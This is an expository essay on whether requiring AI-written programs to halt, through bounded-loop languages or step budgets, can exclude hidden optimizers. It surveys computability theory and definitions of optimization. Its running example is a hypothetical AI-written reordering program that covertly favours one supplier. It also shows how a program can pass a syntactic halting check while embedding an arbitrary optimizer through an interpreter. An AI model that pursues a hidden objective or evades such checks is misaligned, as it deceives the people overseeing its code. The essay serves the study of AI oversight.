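# Can Programs That Are Guaranteed to Halt Still Search and Optimize?

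## The proposal to accept only programs that are certain to halt

A program halts when it finishes its work and stops. Programs written in ordinary programming languages can also run forever, by mistake or on purpose. One proposal for making machine-written code safer is to run a program from an AI system only if it is certain to halt, or certain to halt within fixed limits of time and memory. The proposal rests on old theorems about what one program can determine about another, and on a guess about what a dangerous program needs.

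The proposal addresses the use of programs written by AI, which is now common. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May. Suppose a wholesaler asks such a system for a program that decides each night what the warehouse should reorder. The program runs to tens of thousands of lines and passes every test the wholesaler's staff can think of. They still fear that it contains an optimizer (for now, a program that selects outputs by how well they score on some objective) whose objective is not theirs. For example, it might pick, from the orders that look sensible, the ones that most raise a particular supplier's sales.

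Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried, and reading the whole program could take longer than rewriting it from scratch. The staff would like a tool that takes the text of any program and returns "optimizer" or "no optimizer", always correctly and in finite time. Computer scientists call a question decidable if one procedure that always halts answers it correctly in every case. Two theorems suggest that the staff's question is undecidable.

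### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable. If a procedure H always gave the right answer, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. D loops forever if H's answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong about D, and no such H can exist. A procedure can still be right about a great many programs. Anyone who runs a halting program for long enough will see it halt, but waiting can't show that a program will run forever.

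In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to behavioural properties, which depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. By his theorem, every such property is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. For example, suppose a checker could recognize programs that double their input. To test whether some program halts, one could write a new program that first runs the original, discards its result, and then doubles the number the user supplied. The new program doubles its input if the original halts and never answers otherwise, so the checker would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for any other property that a program that never answers lacks. For the remaining properties, one checks the opposite property instead.

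Rice's theorem covers only behavioural properties of programs. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives an example of a question outside its scope: whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. Whether a program searches through candidates is also outside its scope. This is a mechanism property, which concerns how a program computes, and two programs with identical outputs may differ on it. Even so, no procedure can decide for all programs whether they will ever carry out a search. If a search routine replaces the doubling that follows the doubtful program, the search will run only if the doubtful program halts, so deciding whether the search runs would also decide whether that program halts.

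Both proofs need programs that might run forever. D must be able to loop, and the construction for Rice's theorem uses a program that may or may not halt. Without such programs, neither proof works as written. The proposal is therefore to change the language, since nobody can fix the checker.

### A language in which every program halts

A total language is a programming language in which every program halts on every input. Such languages usually allow only bounded loops, where the number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts, such as "do this ten times" or "do this once for every item on the list". They exclude loops that repeat until some condition holds, because the condition may never hold.

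In 1967 Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, described a language of this kind that is small enough to state in full. It works on registers, each of which holds a whole number from zero upwards, of any size. It has five instructions: copy one register into another, add one to a register, set a register to zero, LOOP, and END. The last two come in matching pairs, like brackets, and the machine repeats whatever stands between them as many times as the number in the register that LOOP names. This program adds Y to X:

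```
LOOP Y
  X = X + 1
END
```

With 3 in X and 2 in Y, the machine performs the middle line twice and leaves 5 in X. Meyer and Ritchie's first example has LOOP X in the top line, and its body raises X on each pass. The machine reads the count only once, on entering the loop, so these changes don't affect the number of passes, and the program doubles X and stops.

Every program in this language halts. Code without loops finishes after as many steps as it has lines. A loop around that code repeats it a finite number of times, so the loop also finishes. The same reasoning applies to any number of nested loops.

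The functions that such programs compute have a name in mathematical logic, the primitive recursive functions. The logician's definition starts from very simple functions, such as adding one or picking out one of two arguments. It lets new functions arise by substituting old ones into each other, and by the scheme

f(x, 0) = g(x)
f(x, y + 1) = h(x, y, f(x, y))

where g and h are functions already in hand. The scheme builds up the value at y from the value at zero, one step at a time, which is what a bounded loop does. Addition comes out by letting g return x and letting h add one to its last argument. Meyer and Ritchie proved that LOOP programs compute exactly these functions. The class takes in multiplication, powers, the x-th prime number and almost anything else that a working programmer would want, and they remark that it takes a fairly careful analysis to find a function outside it.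 The standard specimen is the Ackermann function, which logicians designed to grow faster than any fixed depth of nested loops can follow.

Other total languages can compute more functions than LOOP, but each still misses some computable function that is defined on every input. Suppose the programs of a total language are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and consider the function that runs program n on the input n and adds one to the result. This function is computable because program n always halts. But no program in the language computes it, because its result differs from that of program n on the input n, for every n. Turing used the same trick to derive a contradiction, and here it shows that the language is incomplete.

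### Halting, halting in proportion, halting on a budget

People run together three restrictions that differ enormously in strength.

Every LOOP program is certain to halt, but Meyer and Ritchie acknowledged that this guarantee means little in practice. They showed how to calculate an upper bound on a program's running time from its length and the depth of its nested loops. Ritchie's main purpose in *Program Structure and Computational Complexity*, a draft of his thesis, was to establish this kind of link between a program's text and the resources needed to run it. But the bounds are absurdly high. Three nested loops are enough to compute a tower of twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) as high as the input. For the input 5, the answer has nearly 20,000 digits, and the program needs about as many steps as the answer itself, because each step can raise the largest number in the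 registers by at most one. Meyer and Ritchie observed that a program with a still higher bound might as well contain an infinite loop, because on any input larger than two it would outlast the Milky Way.

A program may instead be required to halt within a time limit that depends on the size of its input. If the wholesaler's program must finish within n² steps for n products, it gets a million steps for a thousand products and a hundred million for ten thousand. Polynomial-time programs, whose limit is some fixed power of the input size, are the best-known case. This restriction rules out towers of twos, but it sets no single limit on a program's work across all inputs, since a longer input always allows more time.

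The strictest version sets the same limit on steps and memory for every input. The simplest way to enforce such a limit is a counter that falls by one with each step and stops the program at zero. The software that runs a language model already does something similar when it cuts off the output after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the model has produced its end-of-text signal. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) cites this case. The paper argues for a tractable limit and suggests something like 2⁸⁰ steps, far fewer than the 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible states of even a one-megabit memory. Even so, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would take two weeks to reach that limit.

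Absolute budgets and limits that depend on input size are both resource bounds. Either one implies that the program halts, but knowing only that a program halts doesn't establish either bound. A step counter works on a program in any language, including one with unrestricted loops, so anyone willing to set a high limit can easily guarantee halting.

### The argument and its two claims

Laid out in steps, the case for accepting only such programs runs as follows.

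1. A program that an AI system wrote may contain an optimizer with an objective that nobody asked for, and testing cannot rule this out.
2. In an unrestricted language, no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts, or whether it has a given behavioural property.
3. The proofs of these results depend on programs that may run forever.
4. People can insist on a language or a step counter that makes every program halt, and can check mechanically that a program complies.
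5. Therefore, people who run only complying programs have protection against hidden optimizers.

The first four steps are sound, although the third covers only two particular proofs, and others might reach similar results without endless loops. The argument depends mainly on the inference to the fifth step, which can be made in two quite different ways.

The exclusion claim is that a total or resource-bounded language cannot express dangerous optimizers. If this is true, the wholesaler's staff only need to check that every LOOP has its END. The recognition claim is that once every program halts, a checking procedure can recognize the optimizers among them. Under this claim, the restricted language may well contain optimizers, but the restriction makes a second stage of inspection possible. Either claim could be true without the other. Each needs testing against all three restrictions, because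 a computation that LOOP can express might take more than a million steps.

The exclusion claim seems to have no outright defender in print. The closest position is an assumption that several writers make about very powerful AI. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the halting problem to the question of whether a program will harm humans. They imagined a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then executes a harmful routine, so predicting the harm would require predicting whether the computation halts. To extend the result to a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, they assumed that it must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and so run any program. They knew that engineers verify programs from restricted classes, for example in train scheduling, but thought this was no use for machines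 meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

The assumption also implies that no program in a total language could be a superintelligence, because no total language can simulate every Turing machine. But this follows from the definition, and the paper does not show that a program needs this ability to pursue an objective effectively, or to do damage while doing so. More recent work makes similar assumptions. In a preprint, Gumbau Mezquita counts a system as generally intelligent only if it is Turing-complete (able to compute whatever any program can) and capable of open-ended self-modification. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, from April 2026, treats sufficient expressive power as presumably necessary for general AI and derives unpredictability from that power.

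Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied to Alfonseca's group within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and CSER thinks even a system that outperformed humans at every task they routinely face would not need to execute them.

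That reply is most convincing when the people who want the guarantee also write the program. The wholesaler's staff did not write theirs, but a restricted language lets them apply the same advice to a stranger's code by forcing it into a class of programs that people can reason about. The reply also counts against the claim that the proposal would exclude highly capable systems. If such systems don't need to run arbitrary programs, forbidding them to do so will not keep them out.

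Melo and colleagues openly advocate the recognition claim. They argue that a guarantee of halting makes other properties of an AI system decidable, especially its alignment, though not necessarily within a practical amount of time. They say plainly that halting does not itself make a system aligned, and call it a desirable starting point. Only one passage comes close to the exclusion claim. It retells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. To prevent such floods, they propose giving the system a score that subtracts a growing penalty for time spent, so that stopping always becomes the better choice eventually. This remedy fits poorly with the exclusion claim, because a system that acts to maximize such a score is an optimizer that halts. A deadline also doesn't limit how much water the broom can carry before it stops.

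Melo and colleagues also want to check something narrower than what the wholesaler's staff want to know. Their test of alignment is a judge function that takes an input and the resulting output and returns true or false, so alignment is a behavioural property. A program that picks the right orders for the wrong reason would pass as long as the orders were right. Whether the staff should call it an optimizer depends on whether that word describes what a program does or how it does it.

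## What counts as search, as an optimizer and as a goal-directed program

Several definitions of "optimizer" compete in writing on AI safety, and they disagree even about very simple programs. Five programs, all of which halt, bring the disagreements out:

- A sorting routine puts n numbers in ascending order. It walks through the list n times and swaps any two neighbours that stand in the wrong order.
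- A thermostat rule reads the temperature and turns the heater on if the room is colder than the setting, and off otherwise.
- A route planner lists every route between two towns that visits no town twice, adds up the length of each, and returns the shortest.
- A linear-programming solver finds, for example, the most profitable order that fits the warehouse and the budget, when profit, space and cost all grow in proportion to the quantities. The limits mark out a region with flat sides, and the solver moves from corner to corner, always to a more profitable one, until no neighbouring corner is better.
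- A table of chess moves holds one strong move for every position and looks up the one it needs. How people make such tables, and how large they get, is a separate matter.

### Search inside the program

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. The definition was written with neural networks in mind, whose inner workings nobody writes line by line. The training process is an optimizer, because it searches for settings of the network that do well on the training task. The trained network may or may not be one too. The paper gives the counterexample of a bottle cap, which runs no search even though a designer optimized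 it to keep water in the bottle.

They also distinguish the objective a system uses in its search from the objective an observer would infer from its behaviour. If engineers train a program to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red, it might end up seeking doors or seeking red things, and a test in the same mazes could not show which. The wholesaler's staff have this problem with their reordering program if the good orders so far have also been the ones that favour one supplier.

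By this definition, the route planner and the linear-programming solver are optimizers, but the other three programs are not. The sorting routine compares pairs of numbers but never forms two complete orderings and scores them. The thermostat rule makes one comparison, and the chess table only looks things up. The definition sets no requirement for how long a search lasts, so the route planner qualifies even though, with ten towns, it stops after trying at most 109,601 routes.

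A program that finds the best answer without trying any others is hard to classify. For example, the order size that minimizes the combined cost of ordering and storage is the square root of 2DK/h, where D is the yearly demand, K the cost of placing an order, and h the cost of storing one item for a year. A program that evaluates this formula returns the optimum without searching. Hubinger and colleagues say they don't know whether search is necessary or sufficient for optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, which is their ultimate concern.

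### Steering towards a small target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances along the way. A building crew with its materials is an optimizing system because if someone removes a wall at night, the crew will put it back. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, since moving one ball changes where they come to rest.

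Flint's main example from computing is a loop that finds the square root of two by repeatedly moving an estimate x a small step in the direction that reduces the error (x² − 2)². If someone uses a debugger to change the estimate mid-run, the loop can correct it. The basin for the code he prints is smaller than he claims, since he takes it to be every number the machine can represent. With his step size, an estimate of 100 jumps to about −3,900 and then moves even further from the answer, and an estimate of −1 settles on minus the square root of two.

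The printed loop repeats until the slope is nearly zero, which a language with only bounded loops would not allow. But from a first guess of 1, it takes only about 1,300 passes. A bounded loop of 5,000 passes would give the same answer and would still correct any interference that came early enough. Flint also suggests a version of the definition with a time limit, under which a system need only tend towards its targets up to some time T. He suggests this because every physical system eventually decays, so none would count as an optimizing system if the definition strictly required endless robustness.

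This test gives some odd results when applied to the memory of a running program. The sorting routine passes the test. If someone swaps two numbers halfway through, its later sweeps will correct the order, provided that enough sweeps remain. A merge sort, which sorts each half of the list separately and then interleaves the halves, returns the same output as the sorting routine for every input, but it fails the test because it can't repair a swap inside a half that it has already sorted. The linear-programming solver passes because it can climb to the best corner from any other. The route planner fails, although it searches. It records the best route so far, and if someone replaces that record with a longer route after the planner has checked the shortest one, the planner will return a wrong answer.

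Flint, however, looks at whole systems, and the verdicts change when the surroundings are included. A thermostat rule with a heater and a room will bring the temperature back after someone opens a window. A chess lookup table with a board and a weaker opponent will reach a won position from many starting positions, even if someone moves a piece partway through, because the table has an entry for the new position. The route planner becomes part of an optimizing system when a driver asks it for a new route after every wrong turn.

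### Optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier put a number on the size of the target, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The calculation needs a preference ordering over outcomes and some way to measure the space of outcomes, such as counting them:

bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose the wholesaler could send any of 1,024 orders tonight, and only four of them, including the one the program picked, raise the favoured supplier's sales that much. Then the choice shows log₂(1,024 ÷ 4) = 8 bits of optimization for that supplier. Sorting ten different numbers selects one arrangement out of 3,628,800, which is about 22 bits.

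The figure describes an outcome, so a lucky shuffle that sorted the numbers would also get 22 bits. Yudkowsky treats a high figure as evidence that some optimization process was at work. Flint contrasts Yudkowsky's focus on how improbable the result was with his own definition, which is based on whether a system would still reach its target after a disturbance.

The formula doesn't include running time. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that it ignores the number of trials, so a program that tries everything scores as well as one that finds the same answer cleverly. That may be a flaw in a measure of intelligence. It also means that a time limit matters to the exclusion claim only if it changes which outcomes a program can reach.

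### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process can produce any candidate, get feedback on its quality and try another, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets only one path through the world. For example, a heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to adjust its course but cannot go back and try another flight. Any claim that it hit a small target therefore depends on what would have happened otherwise.

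Demski objects that the search definition covers only selection. It leaves out thermostats, which may not matter much, but also plants and any missile that steers by formula, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings. He thinks a controller without internal search could still be severely misaligned, though not by explicitly planning a betrayal. Selection and control often occur together. A chess program that searches is a controller in the game, where every move counts, and it selects among moves internally. Effective controllers also often come from a selection process, such as training or evolution.

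Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact, and found exceptions to each. The closest was that only the end result matters in selection, while every step matters in control, but evolution is a form of selection in which every organism matters along the way. He came to suspect that selection and control may be two ways of analysing the same object. Neither requires a program to run forever. In his extreme case of selection, checking takes so little computation that the process checks every option and returns the best, as the route planner does.

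### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, in which people may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the idea into a calculation. An observer starts with even odds that a system is a "device" or an "agent", then updates the odds based on the system's behaviour. A device is best described by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less competently.

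In the experiments, a triangle moved around a small grid with four coloured balloons. Its path could be described as that of a device, which chose each move from its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, or as that of an agent, which headed for one of the balloons with occasional errors. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds overwhelmingly favoured the device description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by roughly 940 to 1. They also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because even a clumsy approach to a hard-to-reach place is difficult to explain as the behaviour of a device.

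Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. They class the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as goal-directed. AlphaGo can play well using this network with its search switched off. The network merely reacts to the board, but describing its weights would take far longer than stating the goal of winning. The chess table counts as goal-directed for the same reason.

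Their general formula adds up utility over an unlimited future, with later amounts counting for less. The unlimited future is part of the goal, and a rule that answers instantly can still be the best policy for that goal. Computation time matters in telling agents from devices. If a device description may be any program, it can include a general-purpose planner, and then every agent can be described as a device by adding the planner's description, which has a fixed length. One remedy they consider is to give less weight to descriptions that take long to compute.

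MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the two-way verdict with a score for a named goal. For each level of success at the goal, they construct the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal. They take whichever of these models best predicts what the system does, and subtract the accuracy of blind guessing:

score = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

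Here s is what the system observes, d is its choice, k is the number of options it has, and m ranges over the models. The sum runs over a finite series of decisions, and E averages over the system's actual behaviour. For a mouse that turns towards the cheese four times out of five, the best model has an average log-probability of −0.50 and a coin toss has −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always turns away also scores 0.69, because the reversed goal predicts its choices equally well.

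Any program perfectly achieves the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces, so achieving some goal isn't enough to make a program goal-directed. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about bottle caps, whose behaviour is optimal for the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring goals about something other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up.

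Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure is objective. In one of their cases, a black hole replaces the cheese, so the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, and random wandering looks like perfect pursuit. This objection is weaker than it seems, because when every behaviour achieves the goal equally well, the only model left is blind guessing, and the formula gives everything a score of zero. Their point about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse's behaviour doesn't show whether its goal is this cheese, any cheese, or not being hungry, and the score depends on which of these the observer writes down. They conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system.

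Some more recent work ascribes goals only to predict behaviour, and some looks at a system's internal structure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ascribes "motivations" to AI systems purely as a model of their inputs and outputs, without claiming that any part of the system corresponds to them. By contrast, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, includes a scale on which a purely reactive system with no representation of a goal is at the lowest level, however well it plays chess. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats goals as representations that combine with each other and with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon and to avoid injury can aim to finish it uninjured. The linear-programming solver handles such combinations easily, because a user can add another limit and run it again. Making a chess table win without ever losing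 its queen would require computing a new table.

### The verdicts on the five programs

| Program | Searches internally | Steers towards a small target | Selection or control | Predictable from a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine | No | Yes, within its own list | Neither, clearly | Borderline: the rule is as simple as the goal |
| Thermostat rule | No | Yes, with heater and room | Control | Borderline |
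| Route planner | Yes | Only with a driver who asks again | Selection | Yes |
| Linear-programming solver | Yes | Yes, within its own memory | Selection | Yes |
| Chess table | No | Yes, with a board and a weaker opponent | Control | Yes |

No program gets a clear yes or a clear no in every column. The definitions disagree mostly because they draw the boundary of the system in different places. The solver changes nothing outside its own memory, so the case for calling it an optimizer depends on what happens in that memory. The thermostat rule has almost no internal workings, and anything it achieves happens in the room.

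The last column depends on the observer as well. Someone who has the route planner's source code can predict its output by running it, without mentioning a goal. Yudkowsky considers the intentional stance worthwhile only if no better description makes talk of optimization unnecessary. The wholesaler's staff have their program's source code, but it is tens of thousands of lines long, so a goal might be the only manageable summary for them.

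### What a checker would have to examine

Once the surroundings and the goal are fixed, Yudkowsky's bits, Demski's control and both predictive measures are behavioural properties, because they depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Internal search and Demski's selection are mechanism properties, which depend on how the program computes those outputs. Flint's definition can be either, depending on where the disturbances happen. If they happen in the room, only the thermostat's outputs matter, but if they happen in the program's memory, one sorting routine can meet the definition while another with identical outputs does not.

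A chess program that searches and a table of the moves it would choose play identically, so a checker for a behavioural property has to give both the same verdict. A checker for search has to flag the program and pass the table. If the wholesaler's staff forbid search, they will still let in a stored policy, a fixed rule from situations to actions computed beforehand, which may be just as effective. If they forbid steering instead, they will have to reject the thermostat. This distinction does not settle whether behavioural properties become decidable once every program halts.

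MacDermott and colleagues warn that their behavioural score can also be misleadingly low if a system pursues something nobody thought to measure. Staff who track stock levels and cost, but not each supplier's share of sales, could get a low score for a program that works to increase one supplier's share. The score applies only to the situations in which it was measured, and two nearly identical policies can score very differently if an early difference leads them into different situations. For these reasons, they saw advantages in examining a network's internal workings, but judged in 2024 that the methods were still at an early stage.

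### What makes an optimizer dangerous

The linear-programming solver is an optimizer by most of these definitions, but it isn't dangerous. Dovetail, a research group that studies optimization, notes that only some kinds of optimization are dangerous and that agents seem especially so. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world.

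A goal-directed program needs an objective about the world. The solver maximizes a weighted total, which concerns lorries and shelves only because the staff read it that way. The program also needs a model, or some way to predict the effects of its outputs. A stored policy is a partial exception, since whoever computed it may already have used the model. Finally, the program needs a channel through which its outputs change something. An order it prints for a clerk to consider has less effect than one it sends directly to the supplier.

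A program that always halts can still have an objective, a model and a channel for acting. It can evaluate the objective in a few steps, and its model can be a short forecast of tomorrow's stock. The channel is whatever the staff connect the program to. The wholesaler's reordering program could try to increase the favoured supplier's sales, predict which orders the staff will find sensible, send those orders, and finish within a second every night.

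## How bounded loops express exhaustive search and step-limited simulation

Suppose a map has 1,000 positions, each with a score, and a vehicle can make one of four moves from any position. The task is to find the ten moves that end on the highest score. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible plans, and a program can try every one of them with two bounded loops:

```
PLAN = 0
BEST = 0
CHOICE = 0
LOOP 1048576
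  P = START
  REST = PLAN
  LOOP 10
    MOVE = REST mod 4
    REST = REST div 4
    P = NEXT(P, MOVE)
  END
  IF SCORE(P) > BEST
    BEST = SCORE(P)
    CHOICE = PLAN
  END
  PLAN = PLAN + 1
END
```

The number in PLAN encodes ten moves, one for each digit when it is written in base four. Plan 27, for example, is 0000000123 in base four, so the vehicle makes move 3, then 2, then 1, then move 0 seven times. On each pass, the inner loop removes the last digit (the remainder after division by 4) and looks up where that move leads in NEXT, the program's model of the map. After ten moves, the program compares the score of the final position with the best so far. When the outer loop ends, CHOICE holds the number of a plan that no other plan beats. By then the program has used its model 10,485,760 times, which takes an ordinary laptop less than a second.

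Some of these lines are shorthand, because the machine that Meyer and Ritchie described can only copy a register, add one to it, or set it to zero. A textbook by Zimmermann (2019), *Computability Theory*, shows how to subtract one using only these operations:

```
Y = 0
Z = 0
LOOP X
  Z = Y
  Y = Y + 1
END
```

Z always stays one behind Y, so with 4 in X the program leaves 3 in Z. Repeating this gives a subtraction that stops at zero. One score is higher than another if subtracting the second from the first leaves more than zero. An IF is a loop that runs once or not at all. The program puts 1 or 0 in a register called FLAG and wraps the conditional lines in LOOP FLAG. Division and remainders come from repeated subtraction. The map is a table of 4,000 entries, which a programmer could write as 4,000 IFs.

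The planner generates candidates, scores them by an objective written in its own code, and returns the best, so it is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It also passes any check that every LOOP has a matching END. If the wholesaler's program used order quantities instead of moves and a forecast of the staff's reactions instead of the map, the same 17 lines could pick the acceptable orders that most increase one supplier's sales.

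A bounded loop's count must be set before the loop starts, but the program can calculate it rather than have it written in its text. If the user supplies the number of moves, d, the program can calculate 4^d by repeated multiplication and use the result as the count for the outer loop. Twenty moves give about 1.1 trillion plans, and the count can be as large as any number the program can calculate. Much faster methods exist for this particular problem, but exhaustive search works for any model and any way of scoring.

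### Bounded minimization

Logicians call the general form of this search bounded minimization. Given a function f, an input x and a limit y, it returns the smallest i from 0 to y for which f(x, i) = 0, or y + 1 if there is none. Zimmermann describes it as a bounded search process and proves that if f is primitive recursive, so is the search. The proof raises the limit one candidate at a time. Write m(y) for the result at limit y. Then m(0) is 0 if f(x, 0) = 0, and 1 otherwise. After that,

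m(y + 1) = m(y) if m(y) ≤ y or f(x, y + 1) = 0
m(y + 1) = y + 2 otherwise

If a candidate up to y works, m(y + 1) equals m(y). If none does, m(y) equals y + 1, and m(y + 1) is y + 1 if candidate y + 1 works and y + 2 if it doesn't. Each value depends only on the one before it, so a bounded loop can compute them all.

The planning problem fits this form if f(i) is the number of plans that score higher than plan i. Only the best plans have f(i) = 0, and the search returns the first of them. Computing f directly means comparing every plan with every other, which takes about a trillion comparisons. The planner gets the same answer in a single pass by keeping the best score so far in a register.

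Ordinary arithmetic also uses bounded search. To find the next prime after p, Zimmermann tests the numbers up to p! + 1, since Euclid showed that a new prime must appear by then. After 7, the limit is 5,041 and the answer is 11. The limit is much higher than necessary, and LOOP has no way to leave a loop early, so the remaining passes take time but don't change the answer. The blogger matklad, in *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, points out that his method for finding remainders is also a search by trial and error with a clear upper limit.

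The unbounded version, written µ, returns the smallest i for which f(x, i) = 0 and runs forever if there is none. Programmers know it as a loop that repeats until some condition holds. Nobody knows whether a µ search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would halt. A bounded search always halts, but if it finds no counterexample, there could still be one above the limit. Adding µ to the primitive recursive functions yields every function that any program can compute.

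### Looking ahead in games

A program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead in chess works in much the same way as the planner, except that it has an opponent. Suppose each side always has 30 moves to choose from, and the program looks four moves ahead, two for each side. Four nested loops of 30 passes visit 30⁴ = 810,000 final positions, and the program scores each one, with higher scores for positions that are better for it. The opponent makes the last move, so the innermost loop keeps the lowest of its 30 scores. The program makes the move before that, so the next loop out keeps the highest of those results. The loop around that one keeps the lowest again, and the outermost loop keeps the highest, together with the move that leads to it.

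If the program uses one loop for each move, its text fixes the depth of the search. To let the user choose the depth, the program can score all the final positions in a list, replace each group of 30 scores with its lowest or highest, and repeat until one score is left. For four moves, the list shrinks from 810,000 entries to 27,000, then 900, 30 and 1. The number of legal moves varies between real positions, but the loops can run up to the largest possible number and skip illegal moves. Even a search to the end of every possible game has a limit, because current tournament chess rules don't let a game go on forever, but the search would take too long to be practical.

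### Running any program for a fixed number of steps

Bounded loops can also express more sophisticated optimizers, as long as their running time has a suitable limit. This follows from a general theorem about all programs with such a limit, which matklad proves for Turing machines using little more than division by two.

A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head over one cell, and a current state from a finite list. In the simplest version, each cell holds 0 or 1. For each state and each symbol under the head, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. For every program in an ordinary programming language, there is a Turing machine that computes the same thing. The proof represents the whole machine using arithmetic.

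The configuration becomes three numbers, S, L and R. S is the number of the current state. L is the binary number formed by the cells to the left of the head, with the nearest cell as the lowest digit. R is the binary number formed by the cell under the head and everything to its right, with the cell under the head as the lowest digit. Suppose the tape reads 1 0 1 0 1 1, with zeros everywhere else, and the head is over the fourth cell. The cells to the left, starting nearest the head, are 1, 0, 1, so L = 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. The cell under the head and those to its right are 0, 1, 1, so R = 0 + 2 + 4 = 6.

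**One step becomes a calculation on these numbers.** The symbol under the head is the remainder when R is divided by 2. Consider the rule "in state 0, on reading 0, write 1, move right and go to state 1". In numbers, it becomes

S → 1
L → 2L + 1
R → R div 2

L is now 11 and R is 3, which correctly describes the tape 1 0 1 1 1 1 with the head over the fifth cell. Moves to the left work the same way with L and R swapped. The table has finitely many rules, so a complete step is a finite list of IFs. One more rule makes the step do nothing once the machine has halted.

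As logicians define it, a primitive recursive function returns only one number, so matklad packs the three numbers into one as 2^S × 3^L × 5^R. In the example, 3,796,875 becomes 44,286,750. Every number has only one prime factorization, so a program can always recover the parts. A longer list fits into a single register the same way, with more primes.

**A loop repeats the step.** If STEP stands for the calculation above, the simulation is three lines long:

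```
LOOP T
  STEP
END
```

After T passes, the registers hold the machine's state after T steps, or its final state if it halted earlier. Suppose a LOOP program can compute, from the input alone, an upper bound on the number of steps the machine will take. A programmer can run that program first, store the result in T, and let the simulation finish. Bounded loops are therefore enough to rewrite any program whose running time has a primitive recursive bound. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, takes this as an obvious sign of how vast the class of primitive recursive functions is.

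Zimmermann proves a stronger version for machines with registers instead of a tape. His step function takes the simulated program's number as an extra input, so a single LOOP program can run any program for t steps. These program numbers get large. A three-instruction program that adds y to x has the number 1,269,420,373,033,475,160,642,134. The program takes 3y + 1 steps, so t is easy to choose in this case.

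The wholesaler's reordering program could therefore consist of an interpreter and one very long constant that encodes an optimizer written in an unrestricted language. Every LOOP would have its END, but from the loops alone the staff would learn only that the program runs some other program.

The simulation also reproduces the original machine's intermediate steps, passing through a coded version of every configuration in the same order. If the original forms plans, scores them and picks one, the simulation does too. A definition of "optimizer" that depends on how a program computes therefore offers no obvious way to avoid the theorem.

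### Kleene's normal form

The logician Stephen Kleene showed how little separates an unrestricted program from a bounded one. His normal form theorem, from 1943, covers every function f that any program can compute. For each there is a number e, the number of a program that computes it, such that

f(x) = U( µy [ T(e, x, y) ] )

Here y encodes a possible record of a finished run. In Zimmermann's version, the record contains a result and a number of steps. T runs program e on input x for that many steps and checks whether it has halted with that result. For the addition program with inputs 2 and 3, the record "result 5, after 10 steps" passes this check, while "result 6, after 10 steps" fails. The µ operator tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until a record passes, and U extracts the result from that record.

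T and U are primitive recursive, so LOOP programs can compute them. Only the outermost search, for y, has no limit. In programmers' terms, Zimmermann writes, any program can be written with a single while loop, which repeats as long as some condition holds.

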